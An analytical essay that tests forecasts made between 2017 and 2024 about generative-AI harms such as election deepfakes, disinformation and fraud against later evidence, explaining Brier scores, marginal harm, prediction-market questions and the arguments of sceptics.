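# Predicted and Realised Harms of Generative AI: A Test of Risk Forecasting

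## How a forecast of harm can be tested

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers, officials and companies forecast that these models would disrupt elections, multiply fraud and flood the public with disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Enough time has passed to compare the forecasts with events, but the evidence seems contradictory at first. In late 2024, many observers concluded that the feared AI election had not happened. Tuquero (2024) collected several of their views in *'Not the AI election'* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the 2026 midterms, US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

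Both statements can be true. The 2024 verdict concerned whether AI had misled voters, while the 2026 figure is the amount campaigns paid, and a campaign can spend a lot on advertisements without influencing voters.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through ordinary editing, staging or a false caption. Disinformation does not require a deepfake. During the 2024 campaign, a video showed a woman who said that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Analysts tied it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, and Tuquero reports that the story was entirely made up and involved no AI. Not every deepfake is disinformation, either. In a database of political deepfakes that researchers at Purdue University built, satire was the most common purpose.

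### Warnings and scorable forecasts

In 2023 researchers warned that AI could help foreign adversaries run influence operations (coordinated, usually covert efforts to shift opinion) faster and more cheaply. This is strictly a warning, with no probability or date, so no outcome can refute it. If the harm doesn't occur at the next election, it could still occur at a later one. A scorable forecast states an event, a deadline and, ideally, a probability, so anyone can check it afterwards. An invented example is "There is an 80 percent chance that, before polls close on November 5, 2024, fact-checkers will document a deepfake of a presidential candidate with more than ten million views."

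A warning that gives no probability can be useful, but it cannot be judged right or wrong once the outcome is known. Even a 5 percent chance that a fake will decide an election may well justify precautions, and an official who waits for a precise number may wait too long.

The verdicts that came after the vote often have the same fault. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) appeared two years after "not the AI election". Neither headline defines what would make an election an AI election, so together they don't establish that a forecast failed and then came true. The criterion could be the number of synthetic advertisements, the number of voters who believed one, or a changed result, and the answer may differ for each.

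The usual grade for a forecast that states a probability is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, one person might give an 80 percent chance that a deepfake will decide a particular election, and another 10 percent. If no deepfake decides it, the first scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second scores 0.1² = 0.01. If one does, they score 0.04 and 0.81.

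A single event reveals little about a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects such events to happen one time in ten, so one good result may reflect luck. Only an average over many forecasts can separate skill from luck. Answering 50 percent to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a useful forecaster has to score lower than that. There have not been many major elections since good AI tools became widely available, so there are few outcomes against which to score forecasts of election harm.

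The score discourages exaggeration. Suppose a researcher believes a harm has a 10 percent chance of occurring but publishes 80 percent to get attention. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58. Publishing 10 percent gives 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which is better because lower scores are better. However, the score doesn't account for how serious each harm is, so a forecaster who is right about nineteen minor harms and wrong about one catastrophe will still score fairly well.

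Forecasts of harm are also harder to test than weather forecasts because people can act on them to prevent the harm. Days after New Hampshire voters received a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue, told Tuquero that the attention "did matter". If Schiff is right, some forecasts failed partly because people listened to them, and the forecasters would get poor Brier scores for useful warnings. A conditional forecast ("if no new safeguards arrive, then...") avoids this problem in principle, but nobody can score it once new safeguards arrive. The claim that a warning prevented the harm could also excuse any failed forecast, so it needs evidence of its own, such as a comparison with places where people had the same tools and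 weaker safeguards.

### From capability to harm

Many forecasts began from a demonstration that a model could do something alarming. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), describes capability tests as "critical, but insufficient". It separates three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as an illustration. Capability tests can show whether a system tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who uses the system, the setting, and whether labels mark the output as synthetic. Effects on society also depend on norms of sharing and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

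For checking forecasts it helps to cut the path a little differently, into four links. Take the claim that a deepfake will change the result of one particular election, and give each link a probability on the assumption that the links before it have held:

1. The tool can do it: a model can produce a convincing fake of the candidate (0.9).
2. Someone uses it for that purpose (0.5).
3. The product reaches people, here a large number of voters (0.2).
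4. It changes what happens (0.1).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.009, or just under 1 percent. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Someone can be 90 percent sure of the first link, and right about it, while the final harm remains unlikely. Perfecting the tool would raise the first number to 1 but the product only to 0.01, unless better tools also raise the later numbers. They may, because more people are tempted to make fakes when doing so is cheaper.

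Multiplying the probabilities can make a harm look negligible if the forecaster adds links and forgets that each probability assumes the earlier links have held. Even if the chance per election is small, the same invented figures give a better than even chance that a deepfake changes at least one result over a hundred similar elections, provided that the later links hold or fail independently from one election to the next. A given link also matters more for some harms than for others. A fake must reach a great many people to swing a national vote, but a fraudster imitating a chief executive needs to reach only one employee with access to the company's bank account.

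In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the expected annual loss from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They did this first for a world with little or no AI and then for attackers with AI. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the models. Their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, partly because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but argues that publishing them lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a warning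 without numbers cannot do.

A model can give attackers useful help in tests without posing a high risk of harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) tested models as assistants to attackers and found that they complied with about 90 percent of requests and gave useful help in about half. The paper still rated the risk from this form of misuse as below high at the time, because the help sped up existing techniques and was useful mainly to people with technical knowledge. It added that a much more accurate model without safety training could change this assessment, so the conclusion applies to the models of early 2025.

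The chain can also weaken at its end, the fourth link. Campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterms, but Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not persuade voters. That is hard to judge from election results alone, since an advertisement can win votes for a candidate who still loses.

### Marginal harm, denominators and attribution

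A harm that involved AI may have happened without it. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with AI minus what would have occurred without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 impostor frauds a year before voice cloning and 1,100 afterwards, and that 400 of the later ones use a cloned voice. A count of AI cases gives 400. If nothing else changed, the marginal harm is 100, because the other 300 would have happened anyway by older methods. If banks tightened their checks in the same year, the marginal harm is higher than 100, but it can't be calculated from the raw totals.

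In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing the risk added by models whose weights anyone can download. An analyst first names the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without such models. The analyst then assesses how much risk the models add and how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Of seven earlier studies of misuse that they examined, six left the analysis incomplete. Their own provisional answers differed sharply by harm, which suggests that "AI misuse" is too broad a category for a single verdict. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people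 made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models tuned to depict a specific person allowed non-experts to make them.

The result of a test depends on its baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search, while *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) measures what advanced AI adds to traditional methods of attack. An open model can add a lot compared with traditional methods and almost nothing compared with a closed model that offers the same help. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their framework covers only known risks and not "unknown unknowns", which limits its use for judging what forecasters overlooked.

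A count of AI cases also needs a denominator, the total it is compared with. Deck notes that the 2026 spending on AI-made advertisements was more than 3,000 times the spending of the 2024 cycle. That puts the earlier sum at no more than about $62,000, a base so small that almost any later spending would look like a huge increase. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertisements, reported in its release *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) that total advertising for the 2026 cycle had passed $7 billion by late October. By that measure, the AI share was under 3 percent. This share indicates how much of what voters saw might have been made with AI, while the growth figure gives some indication of how fast campaigns took up the tools.

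Denominators can also mislead. Meta said after the 2024 elections that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation. That total covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, not everything false on the platform or everything people looked at. A synthetic video with fifty million views could count the same as an obscure caption.

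Testing a forecast also requires attribution, which means establishing both that AI was used in an incident and that it made a difference. Even the use of AI can be hard to establish. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found that 69 percent of the AI-made advertisements it had identified carried no disclaimer, and no federal rule requires one. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and needed a category for cases where nobody could tell whether generative AI had been used. On the second question, when a report did not show whether actual harm had occurred, they imagined the worst case and classified the incident accordingly. That is a reasonable way to map kinds of harm, but it means that the total of 499 cannot be cited as a count of proven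 injuries.

### What each kind of evidence misses

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the forecasts, and each covers only part of the chain.

- Collections of incidents consist of single events that somebody reported publicly, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, they may over-represent sensational deepfakes and tend to miss harms that build up slowly.
- Advertising records show what campaigns paid for, but the trackers "miss less obvious uses of AI", as co-director Michael Franz says in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.
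- Investigations of covert influence campaigns cover only the operations that somebody caught.
- Complaint statistics on fraud depend on victims coming forward, and a victim often cannot tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic.
- Experiments can isolate an effect on belief, but the participants see the material because a researcher put it in front of them, which skips the question of reach.
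- Surveys record what people think and remember, and that may owe more to news coverage than to anything they met themselves.
- Reports to hotlines for sexual abuse imagery can rise because platforms search harder or the law demands more reporting, whether or not the abuse itself has grown.

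## What was forecast from 2017 to 2024

Most of the well-known forecasts from these years are warnings, which are hard to score. The forecasts that can be scored came from less prominent sources, such as a bet over cocktails, two prediction websites and a blog. Sceptics also made predictions, which are often just as hard to score as the warnings.

### Malicious use and deepfakes

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at a workshop at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out what they expected from technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They thought that if defenders failed to prepare, AI would expand existing threats, create new ones and make attacks more effective, more precisely targeted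 and harder to trace.

Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to one person while posing as a friend or colleague, illustrates their reasoning most clearly. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to a huge number of people and fools very few. Spear phishing works better, but somebody has to research the target's contacts and write a plausible message, so criminals save it for targets who are worth the labour. If software does the research and writing, criminals can send tailored messages to many people. People with little money become worth attacking, and the attacker doesn't need to speak their language.

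Brundage and colleagues applied similar reasoning to politics. Their scenarios included realistic videos of heads of state making inflammatory remarks, disinformation written for individual voters in swing districts, and so many bot-written posts that accurate information becomes hard to find. They also imagined chatbots that gain a victim's trust over a long conversation and perhaps, eventually, appear as somebody else on a video call. In early 2018 they thought that recording and authentication technology was still ahead of forgery, but doubted that this would last.

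*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) stated that its scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", since some might prove impossible and others might never happen. Its firmest prediction was that attempts to use AI maliciously would increase as society used AI more. This could have turned out wrong but was unlikely to, and the report itself noted that criminals also use electricity and computer networks. The prediction gave no rate, so either a tenfold rise in AI fraud or a barely visible one would count as correct.

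In a survey cited in the report, 62 percent of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That figure is the share who said yes, and the average probability respondents assigned could have been much lower or higher. It would have been 34 percent if those who said yes put the chance at 55 percent and everyone else put it at zero, or 79 percent if those who said yes were certain and everyone else put it at 45 percent. Whether the prediction came true is also hard to establish. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and they pointed out that investigators may be unable to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation.

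Five months later, in *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) described how a forged video could swing an election. They argued that a fake released just before the vote would have time to spread, but the victim would have no time to disprove it and voters could not take back their decision. Teams in a sports draft also decide within a short window and cannot reverse their choices. Chesney and Citron mentioned a football player who may have lost as much as $16 million in 2016 because somebody posted a genuine, compromising video of him just before the draft.

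Chesney and Citron also discuss the French presidential election of 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and published them all. The operation failed because the hackers left traces, Macron's team had planted false documents to confuse them, and the leak came early enough for journalists to find the flaws. Chesney and Citron treat this as a near miss and conclude that well-made, well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". The same case could support a less alarming view, since it shows how many things an attacker has to get right. Their forecast expresses near certainty but gives no date by which it should come true.

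Two of their other predictions are more specific. They expected deepfakes to produce a "liar's dividend", the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They also wrote that most victims of fake sex videos would, in all likelihood, be women. They based this on an existing pattern rather than on the technology. In a 2017 survey, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to have been victims of non-consensual pornography or of threats to share it. A count of victims could test this prediction for any given year, so it is easier to score than the one about elections, although neither has a date.

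Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at the University of Michigan, made the bleakest prediction. In February 2018 he told BuzzFeed that the situation "just gets worse" the further one looks ahead (Warzel, 2018). That spring, in *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018), he wrote that society was "careening toward an infopocalypse" (usually spelled "infocalypse" in the press). He defined it as a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas, in which people believe either nothing or lies. Readers had reason to listen because he had been among the few to warn about misinformation on social media in mid-2016.

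Ovadya's prediction applied only if society failed to act immediately. He called for systems to track misinformation, reviews of new research for possible harm, technology to prove when and where someone had recorded a video, and changes to the way platforms reward attention. Companies and governments did some of this but left much of it undone, so people can defend the prediction by pointing to the measures taken if they think the collapse never came, or to the gaps if they think it did. Ovadya also named no measurement in the essay, such as a level of trust in accurate news, that would show whether the collapse had happened.

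Other experts gave rough dates. In the Associated Press' *Fears Grow Over Deceptive 'Deepfake' Videos Made To Sway Elections* (2018), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid expected that people would "start to see" deepfakes in the 2018 midterms and the 2020 presidential election. Andrew Grotto, a security researcher at Stanford, thought that people would find it "really hard" to tell real from fake video within a year or two. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, predicted that people would weaponise deepfakes in 2019. Each forecast has a deadline but no threshold for judging whether it came true. Taken literally, a single obscure clip would satisfy Farid's wording, though few readers in 2018 would have thought such a clip worth the alarm.

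In InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, Gary Grossman found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the midterms, but said their potential to affect later elections was growing rapidly. A month before the 2020 vote, experts quoted by MPR News (2020) still thought it was "just a matter of time" before deepfakes appeared more widely. By then Farid was saying that "the slingshot works", meaning that crude methods of deception were good enough.

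In April 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the fears of two political consultants, Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver. The warning was tied to the 2020 margin, when Joe Biden won by 44,000 votes across three swing states. About 22,000 voters changing sides in the right places would have erased that lead. The narrow margin shows that a small effect could be enough, but not that a deepfake is more likely to produce it than a late news story or a good canvassing drive. The title says only that deepfakes "could" decide the election, without giving a probability.

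### Language models and propaganda

The forecasts about text began on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation online, automated production of abusive or fake posts, and automated spam and phishing.

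The announcement was less confident than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build a similar model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. The model also needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it wrote something reasonable only about half the time.

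OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 percent of the size of the full model, and the May version was roughly a quarter. OpenAI judged the May version to be substantially less risky than the full model and thought that many others could already train something comparable. It considered how easy the model was to use, how much human help it needed and whether anyone had misused it, and said it was still uncertain about some of these. OpenAI released a version about half the full size in August and the complete model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

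No wave of propaganda written with GPT-2 followed its release, so people can fairly call the model itself a false alarm, as they often do. But OpenAI never gave a probability for such a wave. To judge whether delaying the full model was worthwhile, someone would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February, when platforms and researchers would have had to deal with it nine months earlier than they did.

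In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on the kinds of writing that a disinformation campaign needs. It worked best when a person selected and edited its output. The researchers judged that foreign governments could use such a system if they chose to. That claim addresses only the first link in the chain from capability to harm.

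*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) was a collaboration between the same Georgetown centre, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. It grew out of a workshop in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and appeared two months after the release. It describes three possible changes to influence operations: lower costs might attract new actors, automation might allow new behaviour such as conversation with individual targets, and the content might become more persuasive or harder to detect.

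Goldstein and colleagues offered possibilities without probabilities, so their report is a warning, but it is easier to check than most because it describes signs to look for. For example, propagandists are easier to detect when they post the same text from many accounts, and a language model can write a different version for each account. Investigators who dismantle a network can check whether it used a model in this way. The report also listed four points for intervention: when a developer builds a model, when users gain access to it, when content spreads and when people form beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues expected no single measure to stop the threat entirely, but thought that several together might make an important difference.

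### Rankings

Some experts ranked the dangers instead. For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London asked 31 people from universities, government and industry to compare 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The participants considered the harm to victims, the profit to criminals, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop. They put audio and video impersonation among the greatest concerns and small burglar robots among the least.

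A ranking can be right even if every item on it is unlikely. Placing impersonation above burglar robots is correct if they cause serious losses to one person in 10,000 and one in a million respectively, and also if the figures are one in ten and one in 1,000. Comparing losses from the different crimes can partly test this ranking, and so far there have been few reports of harm from burglar robots. But the participants combined several criteria, so a crime may rank high because it is hard to stop, even if it hasn't caused the most damage.

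The most quoted ranking, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* of January 2024, placed misinformation and disinformation first among the world's risks over the next two years. It was based on a survey of about 1,500 people from business, government, universities and civil society, who rated how severe each risk would be. They ranked misinformation and disinformation fifth over ten years, behind four environmental risks.

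The Forum also wrote that AI "is amplifying manipulated and distorted information". *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes this line. The Forum's statement helped turn its ranking into a forecast about AI and the 2024 elections. By mid-2024, after votes in Taiwan, Indonesia, India, Britain and France, *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024), an opinion article in the Daily Beast, treated that forecast as nearly refuted.

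It is hard to say what would refute the survey's forecast that misinformation would be the most severe risk over the next two years. The category covers all false information, whether people or AI produced it, so a year with few harmful deepfakes wouldn't disprove the forecast. The two-year window closed in early 2026, but checking the forecast would require comparing the severity of misinformation, wars and extreme weather on one scale, which the respondents' ratings don't provide. The ratings are still useful as a record of how worried informed people were in late 2023.

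### Bets and prediction sites

*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described a bet among researchers on whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The prize was Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" side or tiki drinks for the "no" side.

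Unlike the expert warnings, the terms of the bet specify a kind of person, a number of views and a date. The popular fake of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed posted in April 2018 wouldn't count, for instance, because Obama wasn't running for office. The bet goes only as far as the third link in the chain, reach, and doesn't cover whether the fake would change any votes.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities, ran nearly the same question, and its moderators resolved it as No, so the bet for tiki drinks presumably resolved the same way. Two later Metaculus questions also have definite results: whether a successful deepfake causing real damage would make the front page of a major news source in 2023, and whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025.

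| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Result | Steady forecast with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* get two million views? (2018) | 81 | 20% | No | 23% |
| *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* make a major front page? (2022) | 211 | 75% | Yes | 62% |
| *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* because of a deepfake? (2023) | 187 | 1% | No | 65% |

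The volunteers' final forecasts were extremely accurate, with Brier scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.0001, an average of 0.03. But a final forecast can be very easy to make. By late December 2024, for example, it was clear that no defeated politician had yet blamed a deepfake, and only days remained.

Metaculus also publishes a "baseline score", which is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ p) over the time a question was open, where p is the probability given at each moment to the result that occurred. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0, and one who is always certain and right gets 100. On the question about defeated politicians, the community scored −51.7, the same as someone who put the chance of No, the correct answer, at 35 percent throughout. That leaves 65 percent for Yes, so the volunteers must have thought such a claim likely for a good part of the period.

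The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all three questions. Those figures give an average Brier score of about 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Three questions are far too few to judge the volunteers' skill, but they do show that the 1 percent on the page shouldn't be read as a prediction from 2023.

The questions also measure different things. Whether a deepfake story reaches a front page depends on editors, who were very interested in deepfakes in 2023, and whether anyone complains about a deepfake depends on a losing candidate. Both could happen without the deepfake changing anyone's vote. A fourth Metaculus question, *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), concerned attempts to influence the 2024 presidential election. It closed at 66 percent and was then still awaiting resolution.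 The result depended on what Meta chose to announce, so a covert campaign that Meta missed or did not disclose would count as No.

On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, traders write their own terms. *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt* required one party, or a news organisation aligned with it, to use a fake recording against its opponent in the 2024 presidential race. Joke videos of presidents playing computer games did not count. The question resolved as No. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* required a deepfake meant to influence the same election to reach at least 100,000 voters, and many to go on believing it after it had been conclusively debunked. At one point in the campaign, traders put the probability of this at 26 percent. One trader noted that the robocalls imitating Biden had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, although newspapers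 around the world had covered them.

Some prediction markets covered the kind of catastrophe that politicians had described in 2018. In Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official*, traders bet on whether such a deepfake would cause a military incident involving US troops by October 7, 2025. None did, but a single result is weak evidence of how worried people should be.

### The claim that 90 percent of content would be synthetic

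The most repeated number of the period was an estimate that "as much as 90%" of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026. It appeared in *Facing Reality*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which attributed it to experts. The sentence has a footnote but doesn't include any expert's name or a method. The estimate also doesn't define a unit of online content, whereas Deloitte's projection that AI-enabled fraud could cost Americans $40 billion in 2027 is in dollars.

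The claim then became firmer as others repeated it. Harrison's *Experts* quoted Europol correctly, but its headline stated that 90 percent of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". *Europol on to Next Challenge*, from the security technology site iHLS, credited the figure to "other estimates" and mentioned University College London next to it. Readers who saw all three might have thought that several groups had reached the same number, when all three were repeating a single sentence.

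People who repeated the 90 percent figure also left out Europol's context. Europol defined synthetic media as anything AI had generated or manipulated, which would include a photograph that a phone sharpens with AI. It also wrote that people mostly make such media for gaming or to improve services and the quality of life. The figure was therefore not an estimate of how much online content would be deceptive.

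Whether the forecast came true depends on what "online content" means. If it means everything on the internet, reaching 90 percent would require nine synthetic items for every other item. Suppose a web of 100 billion human-made pages grows by 20 billion a year, and every new page from 2022 onward is synthetic. After four years, 80 billion of the 180 billion pages would be synthetic, or 44 percent. If "online content" means only new material, 90 percent is much easier to reach. Weighting content by how many people look at it would give another answer, since most pages have hardly any readers.

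In April 2025, Ahrefs, a company that sells search software, ran a detector over 900,000 new web pages. It found some AI-written text in 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent appeared to be entirely AI-written. In a separate 2025 measurement, Graphite, a marketing firm, classified about half of new English-language articles as mostly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and neither company counted video, images or older pages.

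The headline's version, "will be", looks wrong by these measures, though they were taken more than a year before the deadline. Ahrefs' broadest figure comes nearest, at 74 percent of new pages. Europol's own wording, "as much as 90%" and "may be", is compatible with any share, so no measurement could contradict it. The forecast was loosely right about the direction, and people who dismissed the figure as absurd in 2022 should probably admit that half of new articles is a large share.

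### The sceptics

In the article about the cocktail bet, Tim Hwang, who directed a research initiative on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT, asked of political deepfakes, "why haven't we seen it yet?" The tools existed and plenty of people had a motive. Hwang returned to the question in *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* (2020), which considers the data, computing power and skill a propagandist needs to make a deepfake. A propagandist who can mislead people with an old photograph and a false caption has little reason to make one. This argument weakens as deepfakes become easier to make, and they became much easier to make over the next few years.

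The Daily Beast article made a related point about governments. Intelligence agencies have had Photoshop for decades and could always have hired voice impersonators, so if good fakes swing elections, it is odd that fakes haven't already done so. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would transform the propaganda of rich states, but it doesn't apply to a teenager or a small-time fraudster, for whom the price of making a fake matters a great deal.

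Simon, Altay and Mercier responded to three common fears about AI and misinformation in *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in a Harvard journal in October 2023. They argued that an increase in quantity would matter little because there is already more misinformation than anyone can read, and a small minority of people consume most of it. They doubted that better quality would matter much, since crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them. They also thought that the evidence for large effects from messages tailored to individuals was weak, and that such messages would still have to reach their targets.

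Kapoor and Narayanan had been making a similar case since that spring. Meta's LLaMA, a language model whose weights outsiders could obtain, had led to predictions of a flood of misinformation, and they argued that none would come. In a follow-up essay, they argued that the main obstacle to spreading misinformation is distribution. AI makes a false story easier to write, but no easier to put in front of people.

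Suppose that a covert campaign costs $100,000, of which $10,000 pays for writing and images and $90,000 for accounts, advertising and evading the platforms' defences. Even if AI makes the writing and images free, the campaign costs only 10 percent less. This assumes that AI doesn't reduce the other $90,000. But a model that writes a different text for each account may help accounts avoid deletion, as Goldstein and colleagues had suggested, and an AI agent that runs hundreds of accounts and answers replies would also cut labour costs. The sceptics' case was therefore strongest for models that only wrote text when prompted.

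Kapoor and Narayanan also emphasise the demand for misinformation. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and it is very hard to convince them of false stories that don't. Extra misinformation therefore competes for the attention of the same partisans. They say this argument applies mainly to polarised countries with close races, where both parties can already reach voters. To show that the fear is old, they cite a 1912 bill that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent, but never passed the US Senate.

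In the 2023 essay, they added that studies had found no meaningful effect of Russian disinformation accounts on attitudes or voting in 2016. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected, citing Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, and the billions spent on political propaganda. The spending is weak evidence that propaganda works, because campaigns also buy things that nobody has shown to work, and in a close race even a tiny effect may be worth the money.

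These sceptical forecasts have the same defects as the warnings. "No tidal wave" has no deadline and no definition of a tidal wave. When Kapoor and Narayanan concluded in 2024 that AI misinformation had had "much less impact than feared", they were judging their own prediction against fears that nobody had quantified either. The Daily Beast called some of the sceptics prescient months before the US election. It also reported that Michael Osborne of Oxford University had changed his mind. In late 2023 he had complained about "AI minimizers" who denied the risk of deepfakes, but he later compared the effect of AI on misinformation to that of a snowball on the ocean.

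One sceptic, the blogger Scott Alexander, did provide numbers. In early 2023 he responded on Astral Codex Ten to the fear of a "chatbot propaganda apocalypse", in which people's online friends turn out to be bots controlled by a company or movement. He thought this would happen to a very limited degree or not at all. He argued that people already ignore strangers who argue with them, that platforms could demand proof of humanity or a small payment, and that anyone who discovered that a friend of a year was an advertisement for Pepsi would never buy Pepsi again. He also guessed that such bots would mainly be used for cryptocurrency scams, but gave no probability for that.

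His five numbered predictions all come due in 2030:

- Fewer than 10 percent of his readers will report a good friend of more than a month who turned out to be, or whom they strongly suspect of being, a chatbot (95 percent).
- The median reader will estimate that at most 5 percent of the accounts they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots (85 percent).
- The same median will be at most 1 percent (60 percent).
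- AI will be unable to write blog posts as good as one of his better ones, meaning at the 75th percentile (45 percent).
- Humans will write most of the ten leading politics blogs on Substack, a newsletter platform (90 percent).

The two Twitter predictions are consistent, and together they imply a 25 percent chance that the median falls between 1 and 5 percent and a 15 percent chance that it is higher. In the fourth prediction, Alexander gave a 45 percent chance that AI would fail to write as well as he does on a good day, which implies a 55 percent chance that it would succeed. His scepticism about propaganda therefore did not come from a low opinion of the technology, unlike that of many people in 2023.

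The terms have a weakness, because readers can only report bots they have noticed or suspect, so a perfectly convincing bot would count in Alexander's favour. If 20 percent of readers had a bot as a friend and only a third of those readers suspected it, the survey would show about 7 percent and the prediction would come true. His readers are probably also more alert to chatbots than most people. Even so, Alexander stated an event, a year and a probability for each prediction, and worried in the same post that he was setting himself up to fail.

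The table lists the main forecasts by date.

| Forecast | Form | Deadline | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will expand threats and create new ones (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Scenarios and conditional warning | About 2023 for the technologies considered | No |
| Deepfakes will put society on course for an "infopocalypse" (Ovadya, 2018) | Conditional warning | None | No |
| A two-million-view deepfake of a candidate (wager, 2018) | Bet | End of 2018 | Yes; it did not happen |
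| A deepfake will tip an election (Chesney and Citron, 2018) | Warning | None | No |
| Most victims of fake sex videos will be women (Chesney and Citron, 2018) | Prediction of a majority | None | Partly, by a count for a given year |
| Deepfakes will appear in US elections (Farid, in the Associated Press, 2018) | Dated prediction | November 2020 | Partly; no threshold |
| Criminals and propagandists could misuse GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Precaution | None | No |
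| Impersonation is among the gravest AI crimes (Caldwell and colleagues, 2020) | Ranking | About 2035 | Partly; order only |
| Language models could change influence operations (Buchanan and colleagues, 2021; Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) | Warning | None | No, but investigators can check specific signs |
| As much as 90% of online content may be synthetic (Europol, 2022) | Second-hand estimate | 2026 | Not as worded |
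| A damaging deepfake will make a major front page (Metaculus, 2022) | Probability | End of 2023 | Yes; it happened |
| AI will not bring a flood of effective misinformation (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023; Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) | Sceptical prediction | None | No |
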